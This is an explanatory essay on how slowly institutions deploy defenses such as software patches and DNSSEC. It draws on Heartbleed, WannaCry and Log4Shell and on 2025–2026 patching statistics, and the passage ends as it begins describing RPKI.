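# How slowly institutions adopt defensive technology, and what that predicts for AI-enabled defense

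## What deployment lag is and how it is measured

Deployment lag is the time between a defense becoming available and it working where it is needed. A vaccine in a warehouse doesn't protect anyone yet, and neither does a software patch on a download page. Organizations often take months, and sometimes decades, to put a working defense in place. If AI produces good defenses, how long will they take to protect hospitals, water plants and small firms?

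Deployment lag matters in debates about AI risk because the same AI model can help both attackers and defenders. An attacker who uses it to find a flaw can exploit that flaw the same day, while a defender has to get the fix onto every affected machine, most of which belong to someone else. Verizon (2026), in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, says that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours", and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a flood of flaw reports and a stagnant capacity to fix them.

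### A flaw and its fix

Suppose a clinic's booking website lets patients upload a photo of their insurance card, which the site reads with a free, volunteer-maintained software library. When the library reads a certain kind of damaged image file, it writes more data into memory than there is room for. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use. An image file built to trigger the mistake and take over the web server is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. A patch is a change to the code that removes the mistake. It becomes an upstream fix once the volunteers accept it into the official version of the library.

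At that point the clinic is as exposed as before. The company that sells the booking software still has to build a new version with the corrected library, and the clinic has to install it. Installing it completes remediation, which means removing a vulnerability from a system in use by patching, replacing or disconnecting the system.

Real software often depends on much longer chains. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) tracked flaws through Maven, a distribution system for Java software in which one package may depend on a second, which depends on a third. The mean time from a flaw to its resolution was 215 days at level 0 of the chain and 2,075 days at level 10. The mean time spent at a single level was far shorter, and it fell along the chain from 146 days to 59. A good part of the 2,075 days is therefore the sum of ordinary delays, so a fix can take years to pass through a long chain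 even when each maintainer is fairly prompt.

### The six stages

Any defense goes through roughly the same stages before it protects anyone. The table lists an end point for each stage so that its length can be measured.

| Stage | What ends it | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognition | The people responsible accept that the threat is real | The volunteers confirm a report of the flaw |
| 2. Creation | A working defense exists | They publish the upstream fix |
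| 3. Approval | Someone with authority allows its use | The vendor tests a new version and the clinic's manager agrees to it |
| 4. Payment | Someone commits the money and the staff | The clinic books a contractor for an evening |
| 5. Installation | The defense runs where the danger is | The contractor updates the web server |
| 6. Checking and upkeep | Someone confirms that it works, and keeps it working | A scan finds no trace of the old library, and nobody later restores a backup that contains it |

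The order can vary, since some organizations have the money long before they have permission. Strictly, deployment lag begins when stage 2 ends. The earlier stages still matter, partly because a defense that became available late can make an institution look slow, and partly because every organization has to recognize the threat for itself, which may happen long after a fix exists.

Stage 6 is the stage most easily left out of the figures. Omelchenko (2026) warns in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, a study of patching schedules, that a closed ticket in a tracking system does not prove that the machine is protected. Flaws also return after they are fixed. Voicu and Fouque, in *Time-to-Patch Metrics*, describe how new machines at the software company Elastic were sometimes built from an outdated template, so a day-old machine could have a 100-day-old flaw.

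Total duration does not show how long each stage took. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) used public issue trackers and could not separate time spent waiting for someone to be free from time spent on the repair. Waiting time and repair time need different remedies. A tool that writes patches in a minute shortens the repair, but not the wait at a clinic whose contractor comes on the first Monday of the month.

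### The remediation curve, the median and the tail

A remediation curve plots the share of affected systems still unfixed against the time since the fix was released. Suppose 1,000 machines need a patch and their owners fix half of the remaining machines every 30 days. Then 500 are unpatched at day 30, 250 at day 60 and 125 at day 90. The median time to patch, by which half of the machines have the fix, is 30 days. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half-Life* calls this the half-life, a term borrowed from physics.

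Now suppose nobody can ever update 100 of the 1,000, perhaps because they run equipment whose maker has gone out of business. The number open among the other 900 still halves every 30 days, so the total open after t days is 100 + 900 × (1/2)^(t/30).

| Day | Open, if owners can fix all 1,000 | Open, if 100 can never be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 500 | 550 |
| 60 | 250 | 325 |
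| 90 | 125 | about 212 |
| 180 | 16 | 114 |
| 360 | 0 | 100 |

The 100 machines are the tail, meaning the systems still unprotected long after most have been fixed. They raise the median only from 30 days to 35, so the two fleets look nearly equal by that measure, even though a year later one has no unprotected machines and the other has 100. Those machines will stay unprotected for as long as they are in service.

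Real curves look more like the second fleet. The security company Qualys tracks flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which is kept by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Its report *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) found that 35% of the 2025 cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. If owners had continued at that pace, about 3% would have been open at day 91. The actual share was 21%, falling to 9% after a year. Qualys attributes the remaining cases to machines too critical to interrupt, machines with no clear owner, old designs, narrow maintenance windows and too little automation. The company sells automated remediation, which is a reason to be cautious about its conclusion that only automation will help.

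### When the clock starts, and when it stops

Deployment lag is the time from when a fix becomes available to when a machine is protected. Studies that report "time to fix" often measure different intervals, and the three described here suit their papers' questions but don't measure deployment lag. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) measures from when a programmer introduces the flaw into the code, which may be years before anyone knows of it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) measures from when somebody reports the flaw. The Red Hat data in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* run from public disclosure to the first security advisory from Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, so they end possibly before any customer has installed the fix.

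Qualys measures patching time in two ways from the same records. One measure starts when CISA lists the flaw, and the other starts when a scanner first finds it on the machine. In 2025 the median was 13 days by the first measure and 9 days by the second. The second measure leaves out the time before the scan, so it understates how long machines are exposed at organizations that scan infrequently. A firm that scans once a quarter and patches within a week of each scan can report a median of a week, even if some machines were vulnerable for three months.

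The total time an organization is exposed to a flaw can be much longer than its deployment lag. Qualys reports that attackers had a working exploit for a flaw in WinRAR, a common program for compressing files, 110 days before the flaw became public, and that organizations then took 137 days on average to fix it. The exposure lasted 247 days, but only the 137 days institutions took to install the patch count as deployment lag. The first 110 days count as recognition and creation, because defenders had no patch and no warning.

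### Averages that leave out what nobody fixed

The figure security teams report most often is mean time to remediate (MTTR). Teams commonly calculate it from closed cases, because open cases have no closing date. Cyentia Institute's *Survival in Application Security* gives a simple example. A team closes two of its ten findings, both after one week, so its average time to close is one week, even though the other eight are still open a month later.

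Voicu and Fouque found the same error in data on 833 flaws from an old Elastic test environment that had no automatic patching. Elastic had closed 322 of the flaws, in a median of 5 days. With the open flaws properly counted, the median was 527 days. They chose this environment to make the point. In Elastic's production systems, where patching is automatic, the methods roughly agree (the closed-only median was about 33 days, when about 54% of flaws were still open). The error is therefore smallest in the organizations that patch best. It grows with the share of systems that nobody fixes, which can be large. The security-testing firm Cobalt found in *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* that 52% of the flaws its testers reported were never fixed.

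Tenable's *What Is the Lifespan of a Vulnerability* excluded flaws that nobody had ever remediated because they "can skew the overall results", but in a study of deployment lag those flaws are a large part of the result.

A tempting repair is to pretend that every open flaw closes today. Elastic tried this, and the median came out near 33 days or near 19 depending on whether the snapshot fell after the monthly round of patching or just before it, with no change in how anyone worked. The better method comes from medicine, where researchers have long had to handle patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Statisticians call such cases censored, and the usual way of including them is the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

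S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t), the share of machines still unpatched at time t, is the product of (1 − d/n) over each day up to t on which someone patched a machine. Here n is the number of unpatched machines under observation just before that day's patches, and d is the number patched that day. Suppose a study follows ten machines. Owners patch two on day 7, which leaves 8/10, or 80%, unpatched. On day 20 the study ends for four of the unpatched machines. On day 30 owners patch two of the remaining four, so the unpatched share falls to 80% × 2/4 = 40%, and the median time to patch is 30 days. Averaging only the four patched machines would have given 18.5 days. The method assumes that the machines that dropped out were no more neglected than the ones that stayed, which may be false in a badly run network.

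*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that Verizon's yearly breach study adopted this kind of analysis in place of a year-end snapshot of which flaws had been closed. The choice matters because, in Qualys' data, the median time to fix the flaws that owners did fix was 9 days in both 2024 and 2025, while the share of all flaws still open at day 28 rose from 27% to 35%.

Omelchenko mentions in passing that MTTR can suffer from censoring, but his main objection would hold even if every system got its fix. An organization that patches in scheduled windows T days apart, and clears a fraction α of its backlog in each, has an average delay of

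T/2 + T × (1 − α)/α.

Arithmetic alone shows that two very different patching schedules can have the same average lag. If a window every 60 days fixes every machine, the average is 30 days. If a window every 15 days fixes 40% of the machines still unpatched, the average is also 30 days: an average of 7.5 days until the first window, plus an average of 22.5 more days until the machine is fixed. But if a patch comes out just after a window, the second organization has fixed 40% of its machines by day 15, when the first has fixed none, and still has about 5% unpatched at day 90, a month after the first has finished. The frequent windows do better in Omelchenko's model, where the two-month schedule uses up 17.4% of the capacity to keep pace with an attacker who adapts and the two-week schedule uses up 1.3%. His inputs are invented for demonstration, so his percentages don't describe any actual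 company.

Whether a reported figure is a mean or a median needs checking, because the two can differ by a factor of two or more in data with a long tail. The Center for Internet Security, for example, quotes a 43-day figure from Verizon as a mean when it is a median.

### Counting flaws and counting organizations

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at the cloud accounts of companies' outside suppliers, particularly those with missing or badly set up multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Half of all the findings were resolved within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs.

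Both figures can be true because an organization that fixes nine of its ten findings scores 90% when the measure is the share of findings fixed, and zero when the measure is whether it fixed them all. The gap widens as the number of findings grows. If each finding had an independent 90% chance of being fixed, an organization with 20 of them would fix them all only 12% of the time.

The same difference probably explains why two figures for known exploited flaws seem to contradict each other. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, and by that measure owners had closed 91% of the 2025 cases by the end of the observation period. Verizon reports that organizations "fully remediated" 26% of such flaws, and the news site CyberScoop says this figure covers more than 13,000 organizations. Verizon's executive summary does not define "fully remediated," but the phrase most naturally means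 that an organization fixed a flaw everywhere it occurred. The two samples also differ, which may explain part of the gap.

The better count depends on the threat. For a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, the number of vulnerable machines matters most. For an attacker who wants to get into one particular hospital, a single vulnerable machine may be enough, so the share of organizations that have fixed all their machines is a better measure. A count of machines also gives the most weight to whoever owns the most machines. A bank with 200,000 computers counts four times as much as a thousand water utilities with 50 each, combined. A scanning company's data also leaves out any utility that doesn't run a scanner.

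## Heartbleed, EternalBlue and Log4Shell: how fast known software flaws were fixed

The speed of patching is better documented for Heartbleed, a flaw announced on April 7, 2014, than for most flaws, because anyone could test a web server for it from outside. A team of university researchers tested servers across the internet for two months. The evidence on EternalBlue (2017) and Log4Shell (2021) is less complete, but official reviews of both help explain why organizations left machines unpatched after a fix was available.

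### Heartbleed: days for most sites, months for the rest

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. In 2012 its developers released a feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. The vulnerable versions did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove it is genuine. The patch makes the server discard any message shorter than its stated length.

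A fix for Heartbleed came quickly. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on March 21, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told the OpenSSL team on April 1, and the team published the corrected version on April 7. A few companies, including Cloudflare and Akamai, heard early and patched before the announcement. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper, whose widely used products include OpenSSL, learned of the flaw only when it was announced.

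Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimate that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable at first. The range is wide because hardly anyone had paid attention to Heartbeat before the announcement, so the researchers had to infer the starting point from the server software that sites ran. Two days later their first scan found 11.5% still vulnerable. Roughly half to four-fifths of the vulnerable sites had therefore been safe within 48 hours, which puts the median time to patch at about two days or less. Every one of the 100 most popular sites had the fix by then. (The scanner missed some vulnerable servers, so the true shares were a little higher.)

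Patching nearly stopped after about two weeks. On June 4, 3.1% of the popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable, which was between 6% and 13% of those vulnerable at the start.

Across all encrypted web servers on the public internet, the vulnerable share fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same eight weeks. About half of that drop came between April 22 and 23, when a handful of hosting companies patched their machines. At the first scan, ten networks held 57% of the vulnerable servers but under 9% of all encrypted servers. A few firms, rather than many small owners acting separately, therefore decided when a large share of the vulnerable servers got the fix.

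Many of the machines that remained vulnerable were devices their owners probably could not patch. The researchers' full scan on April 24 found 588,686 vulnerable machines, and 56% of them were embedded devices, meaning computers built into other products, such as printers, firewalls, storage drives and security cameras. OpenSSL's fix had been available for 17 days, but a camera's owner needed updated software from the camera's maker.

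### Patched sites with exposed keys

The Heartbleed patch stopped further leaks, but an attacker who had already copied a site's private key could still impersonate the site. To be safe again, the site's owner had to create a new key, get a new certificate (the file browsers check to confirm a site's identity), and ask the issuer to revoke the old one.

Of the machines that Durumeric and colleagues found still vulnerable to Heartbleed on April 9, two days after the announcement, 73% were patched within a month. Only 10.1% of the vulnerable popular sites replaced their certificates in that time. Among the sites that did, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection, and only 19% revoked the old certificate.

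These sites had already missed the first 48 hours, so they were probably less careful than average. But a second study, *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014), found similar results for extended-validation certificates, which issuers grant only after stricter identity checks. Weeks after the announcement, owners had not reissued 67% of the vulnerable ones and had not revoked 88%.

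Owners may have been slow to replace certificates after Heartbleed because nobody could tell whether a given key had leaked. In 2008, a flaw in Debian, a version of Linux, had made keys so predictable that attackers could list them all, and every affected owner knew that the old key was worthless. Owners patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian flaw but replaced certificates more slowly, and Durumeric and colleagues suspect that the less certain risk explains the slower replacement. Cost was also a factor. Cloudflare estimated that mass revocation would add about $400,000 a month in network traffic costs, because browsers have to download the lists of revoked certificates. StartCom, which issued certificates for free, continued to charge for revoking them.

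All these sites count as fixed on an ordinary remediation curve. For Heartbleed, a curve tracking full protection would have flattened much earlier than the patching curve, with a much larger share of sites still exposed.

### The notification experiment

Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers tested whether telling operators about their vulnerable machines would help. They excluded embedded devices and two organizations that did not run the machines registered to them, then looked up the contact address for each remaining network. They randomly split the contacts into two groups. On April 28, they emailed each of the 2,308 contacts in the first group a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to instructions. The second group got the same email on May 7.

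| Share of contacts who had patched at least one listed machine | Emailed April 28 | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

Within eight days, the email raised the share of operators who had started patching by 12.7 percentage points, a 47% relative increase. That is a large effect for a message that costs almost nothing to send. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the publicity around Heartbleed cannot explain the difference.

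The measure is generous, though, because an operator with 200 vulnerable servers counted as having reacted after fixing one. After the second group received its email, both groups levelled off at about 57%, so about 43% of the operators had still not patched a single listed machine a couple of weeks after being notified.

Seventeen operators answered a short survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed and had done some work on it. To explain why some servers were still unpatched, they most often said that they did not control those servers or that their own scans must have missed them. The sample is small and the respondents were friendly, but their answers fit the result. The email supplied a list of machines, which helps someone who knows about the flaw and believes the job is finished, but not a hosting company whose customers run the servers themselves.

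### EternalBlue: eight weeks of warnings

EternalBlue is an exploit, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It let an attacker run programs on another machine over the network without a password or a click from anyone. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and on May 12 criminals used it in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. On June 27, over three months after the patch, a second worm called NotPetya used the same exploit. NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could expose a network of patched ones.

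England's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst-hit victims of WannaCry. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending auditor, lists what NHS bodies had heard beforehand:

- In 2014 the government wrote to all NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, that they needed "robust plans" to move off the old Windows XP by April 2015.
- In July 2016 two official reviews warned the Department of Health that cyberattacks could cut off access to patient records.
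- On March 17 and April 28, 2017, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts asking trusts to install Microsoft's patch.

The WannaCry attack came eight weeks after the first of those alerts and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts. The worm locked 34 of them out of their devices, and the other 46 lost service for related reasons, such as having shut down their email as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that about 19,000 appointments were lost, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been greater if a security researcher had not found a way to switch the worm off the same evening.

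Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. Windows XP was the smaller part of the problem. It still ran on about 5% of NHS equipment, including some scanners that only the manufacturer could update, and Microsoft released no public patch for it until after the attack.

Each NHS trust was responsible for its own security. NHS Digital could advise trusts but could not order them to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to find out which organizations had followed an alert. NHS Digital offered voluntary inspections, and by the day of the attack it had inspected 88 trusts, none of which passed. In its own review, NHS Digital concluded that organizations with fairly mature security mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones did not. Trusts generally overestimated how ready they were and had not considered poor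 computer security a risk to patients.

The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between whether a trust was infected and the official rating of its leadership, though inspectors had not looked specifically at computer security when they gave those ratings. Infected trusts tended to be large, and 23 of the 34 had more staff than the median trust. Some trusts said mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain, and the worm spread furthest in large Windows networks.

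Installation went much faster once the attack started. NHS England told trusts to confirm by midnight on May 12 that they had installed the patch, and two days later 44% of family doctors' practices had it. Some of those practices may have patched before the attack, so the share that did so over the weekend could be lower. Even so, the work of installing the patch can hardly explain the eight-week delay. The delay arose mostly because some trusts had not accepted that they were at risk, and there was no check to identify them.

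The trusts had some excuse for patching slowly. NHS Digital issued 39 alerts between March and May 2017, and staff cleared this one by working overtime through a weekend, which no hospital could do for every alert. Trusts also had defenses other than the patch. Properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even if machines were unpatched, and trusts could have disconnected the Windows XP equipment from the rest of the network, though staff would then have had to carry some results around by hand.

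### Log4Shell: finding the software first

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log events, such as failed logins. In some versions, if the logged text contained a certain kind of instruction, Log4j fetched a program from an address in the text and ran it. An attacker could type the instruction into a login box and take over the server behind it. An engineer at Alibaba reported this flaw, Log4Shell, to the volunteers who maintain Log4j on November 24, 2021. They released the first public fix around December 10, just as the flaw became widely known. That fix was incomplete, and three more releases followed before the end of the month, so organizations that had quickly installed the first one had to update again.

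For many organizations, the hardest step was finding out which of their systems contained Log4j. A hospital's inventory lists its billing and scheduling systems but not the libraries inside them. Searching for the library's name can miss a copy, because Java programs usually arrive as a single compressed file with the libraries packed inside, sometimes in further compressed files. The hospital then has to ask each vendor, and the vendor may have to ask its own suppliers.

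In December 2021 Google's Open Source Insights team counted more than 35,000 packages affected by Log4Shell on Maven Central, the main public collection of Java software, or over 8% of the collection. Most of those packages used Log4j only through another package, so the fix had to pass along the kind of chain that *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* measured. Programmers also copy code from one system into another. Moody's Ratings' *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026) names this reuse as one reason the same flaw turns up in many places, and warns that AI coding tools can reproduce the flaw.

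The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, found in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that nobody had a complete list of where Log4j was in use. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted.

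Later counts support the board's forecast. In scans up to October 2022, Tenable found the flaw on 2.5% of machines, down from about 10% in December 2021, but 72% of organizations still had at least one vulnerable machine. Of the vulnerable machines, 29% had previously been free of the flaw, which typically returned when someone installed new software containing an old copy of Log4j. Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, reported in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, although a safe version had been available there for nearly three years. Many of those downloads probably come from automated build systems that keep fetching an old version until someone changes their instructions.

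### Patching in 2025 and 2026

Security teams now have many serious flaws to fix at once. The median organization in Verizon's 2026 report had 16 flaws from the KEV catalog to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and CyberScoop reports that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

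AI probably doesn't explain that decline. Verizon collected its incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes was before the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding.

A growing workload explains more of the slowdown. Abbasi reports that Qualys, which supplied part of Verizon's patching data, recorded 295.8 million cases of KEV flaws on its customers' machines in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025. Owners had closed about 216 million cases by day 28 in the first year and 343 million in the second, an increase of nearly 60%, but the share still open at that point rose from 27% to 35%. Some of the growth in cases could mean that Qualys scanned more machines, so Verizon's median number of cases per organization, which rose by almost half, is safer evidence of a growing workload.

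Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, concluded that telling people to patch faster no longer makes sense: "We have reached the speed of light." IT Brew reports that organizations, at best, fix 30% to 40% of known exploited vulnerability (KEV) cases within a week of detecting them. According to Pogorelec (2026), 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. Pinto recommends defenses that limit what an attacker can reach, such as dividing a network into separate parts.

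Heartbleed suggests that the limit Pinto describes applies more narrowly, to teams that must sort, test and approve a long queue of patches one at a time. In 2014, administrators using ordinary tools secured about half or more of the vulnerable popular sites within two days. But Heartbleed was a single, widely publicized flaw in one library, and administrators could put other work aside to fix it. The limit also need not apply where updates install automatically.

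### Why the medians disagree

In October 2026 the credit-rating company Moody's reported a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be exploited, about twice Verizon's figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* also gives a median of 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation. Earlier that year, Moody's had reported that companies whose debt it rates took a median of roughly 59 days to patch flaws that ransomware gangs use, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*.

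| Median | Flaws | Clock starts at | Systems | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | KEV flaws that owners did fix, counted machine by machine | Detection | Qualys customers | Abbasi |
| 43 days | KEV flaws, until fully patched | Detection | Over 13,000 organizations | CyberScoop |
| 87 days | Known exploited flaws | Public disclosure | Organizations in Bitsight's data | Infosecurity Magazine |

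Part of the gap between 43 and 87 days comes from when the count starts. Verizon counts from the day a scanner finds the flaw on a system, and Moody's counts from the day the flaw becomes public. Suppose a flaw becomes public on March 1, a company's scanner finds it on April 10, and the company finishes patching on May 23. The fix took 43 days by Verizon's method and 83 by Moody's.

The samples differ as well. According to *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), Verizon's patching data come from scanning companies, including Qualys and Tenable, so they describe organizations that pay someone to look for flaws. Moody's used data from Bitsight, which examines companies' internet-facing systems from outside and can therefore include firms that never scan. The Moody's data also cover flaws disclosed over the two years up to February 2026, and Moody's cautions that repair times may have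 changed since. The published figures do not show how much of the gap each difference explains. The 87 days are probably closer to the deployment lag, because vendors often publish a flaw and its fix together.

Surveys give much faster figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked 900 organizations how quickly they fix serious flaws in running systems. According to SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*, 9% said within 24 hours and 74% said one to seven days. If those answers are accurate, 83% of organizations fix serious flaws within a week, whereas in the scanning data the best performers closed 30% to 40% of cases in that time.

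The most likely reason for the difference is that people describe their usual practice, or their target, and leave out the cases that took much longer. They also cannot report on machines they have forgotten, as the Heartbleed operators had forgotten some of theirs. Bias from the survey's sponsor, Miggo Security, does not explain the difference, since slower answers would have supported its chief executive's argument that patching is too slow to be the first line of defense.

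### What is left in the backlog

A count of open flaws can make repairs look slower than they are, because it leaves out flaws that have already been fixed. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) describes data from Detectify, a company that tests the internet-facing systems of 1,293 customers. Of the serious flaws open on the day of the count, 86% in the United States, 92% in the UK and 97% in the Nordic countries had been exposed for more than 90 days.

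Those shares are a poor measure of how fast teams usually work. A team might find 100 flaws a month, fix 90 of them in exactly a week and never fix the other 10. After three years it would have 360 flaws that nobody will fix and about 21 that are less than a week old and will be fixed. Of these 381 open flaws, 330 (87%) would be more than 90 days old, even though the team fixes nine out of ten flaws within a week. Detectify's customers are slower than that, but their data show the same effect. Nordic customers had the oldest backlog but had also closed the largest share of their serious flaws, 31.9%, against 20.7% in the United States and 18.6% in the UK. Owners also leave some old flaws open on purpose, for instance on a system they are about to retire.

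The differences between sectors are harder to dismiss. Consumer goods companies fixed 46.2% of their serious flaws within 90 days of detection, technology companies 37.4%, financial firms 30.6%, manufacturers 23.9%, and public bodies 8.3%. According to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*, Moody's also finds that health care, education and public finance often patch more slowly than technology and telecommunications companies.

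Rickard Carlsson, Detectify's chief executive, told Help Net Security that public bodies are held back by old systems, divided ownership, slow purchasing, a shortage of specialists, and services they cannot easily take offline. He said a security team may know exactly what to change but still find that the system belongs to another department or depends on an old vendor.

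## DNSSEC, RPKI and multi-factor authentication: security standards that took decades

The owner of a web server could stop Heartbleed leaks by installing one patch. DNSSEC and RPKI, which protect the internet's directory of names and its routing, work only when one group publishes signed records and another checks them. DNSSEC is still only partly deployed nearly three decades after its first standard, and so is RPKI after about 15 years of service. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) protects an account as soon as its owner turns it on, even if no one else uses it, but people were also slow to adopt it until large providers made it compulsory.

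### DNSSEC: signing and checking names

When a patient types in a clinic's web address, the patient's computer gets the site's numerical address from a resolver, a server usually run by the internet provider. The resolver looks up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and keeps a copy for later requests. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could make a resolver store a false address. Everyone who then used that resolver to reach the clinic's site would be sent to the attacker's machine, with no way to notice.

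DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) lets resolvers detect false answers:

1. The company that runs the clinic's DNS records signs them with a private key and publishes the signatures and the matching public key.
2. The operator of the level above, such as .com, publishes a signed fingerprint of the clinic's public key.
3. A resolver that checks signatures starts from the key of the DNS root, which it already holds, and works down through .com to the clinic.
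4. If the signatures don't match, the resolver withholds the answer.

The first two steps are for signing the name, and the last two are for checking the signature. DNSSEC protects patients only if the name is signed and their resolver checks the signature.

The first DNSSEC standard came out in 1997 and the current version in 2005. The DNS root has been signed since 2010. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) reports that 1,372 of the 1,498 top-level domains, such as .com and .org, were signed by July 2021. A much smaller share of the ordinary domains below them is signed.

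| Date | Signing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 0.6% of .com names and 1.0% of .org names had a key | 12% of resolvers checked |
| May 2024 | 9.4% of the million most popular names | About a third of users had a resolver that checked |
| 2025 | 7% of names had the full chain | 36% of users |

The 2016 figures come from *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017), which followed about 150 million names for 21 months. The later ones come from *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) and *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), both published by APNIC, the registry that allots internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The rows count different things, so the rise in checking from 12% of resolvers to 36% of users is not a true growth rate. *Some DNSSEC Measurements* (Huston, 2025) lists providers and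 countries where checking has been switched off, including Portugal, where only 10% of users still had a resolver that checked.

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the name is signed and the resolver checks the signature, so the protected share is much smaller than either column suggests. In 2024 about 3.2% of the queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names. If the third of users with checking resolvers looked up signed names at the same rate, DNSSEC protected about 1% of lookups. The share of Cloudflare's queries that are for signed names has since risen, to 10.36% in September 2026 according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). Cloudflare counted only 0.54% of queries as validated end to end, but this is a stricter measure that also depends on the user's side asking for signatures.

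Many owners who try to sign their domain names don't finish the setup. Chung and colleagues found that about 30% of the names with a key had no fingerprint of it at the level above, so no resolver could check them. The Swedish hosting company Loopia had signed more than 131,000 names but published a fingerprint for only one, and that fingerprint was invalid. When the researchers asked these companies why, an administrator at one wrote, "I don't think DNSSEC has a high priority anymore".

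Publishing the fingerprint is difficult because it may have to pass through four parties. *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), a report by the security committee of ICANN, which coordinates internet names, describes the usual route. The DNS company gives the clinic the details of the key, the clinic enters them at the registrar that sold it the name, the registrar forwards them to the operator of .com, and the operator publishes the fingerprint. A clinic manager who has never heard of DNSSEC therefore has to carry cryptographic data between two companies. *Understanding the role of registrars* (Chung, Levin and colleagues, 2017) found that 40% of owners who used an outside DNS company did not complete the steps.

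Software can do all of this without the owner, and the operators of several country domains, including .ch, .cz and .se, already use it. The operator of .com, which holds 42% of the world's domain names, needs ICANN's approval first. Differences between the existing systems delayed that approval, and the engineers published their common guidelines only in July 2026.

### Why early adopters gain little

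Suppose false DNS answers cost an online shop $2,000 a year on average, and signing its DNS records costs $1,000 a year, including outages caused by its own signing mistakes. Signing prevents the loss only for customers whose resolvers check the signatures.

| Customers whose resolvers check | Loss prevented | Shop's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 10% | $200 | −$800 |
| 36% | $720 | −$280 |
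| 50% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The first shop to sign loses $1,000 a year, and signing becomes profitable only after half of its customers have resolvers that check signatures. Internet providers have a similar problem, because checking is useless until shops sign. And if a shop makes a mistake in its signatures, customers of a provider that checks can't reach the shop, while customers of a provider that doesn't check notice nothing. The provider that checks gets the complaints, even though its customers and the shop get most of the benefit.

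Everyone can therefore act sensibly and still end up at zero, even though the shop would be $1,000 better off if every provider checked. *SoK* (2024), a survey of RPKI research, describes the same circular problem, in which operators don't want to deploy RPKI because few others have.

An outsider can break the circle by paying part of the cost. The registries for the Dutch and Swedish domains, .nl and .se, charged less for correctly signed names and tested them every day. Chung and colleagues report that 47% of .nl names and 14% of .se names had DNSSEC, compared with 0.6% of .com names at the time.

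### RPKI: publishing records and rejecting bad routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbors pass the announcement on. The original system had no way to check these announcements, so a network could announce someone else's block, by mistake or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for the owner. Routers also prefer the more specific of two announcements, so they choose a false announcement for part of a block over the owner's announcement for the whole block.

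RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) adds a check:

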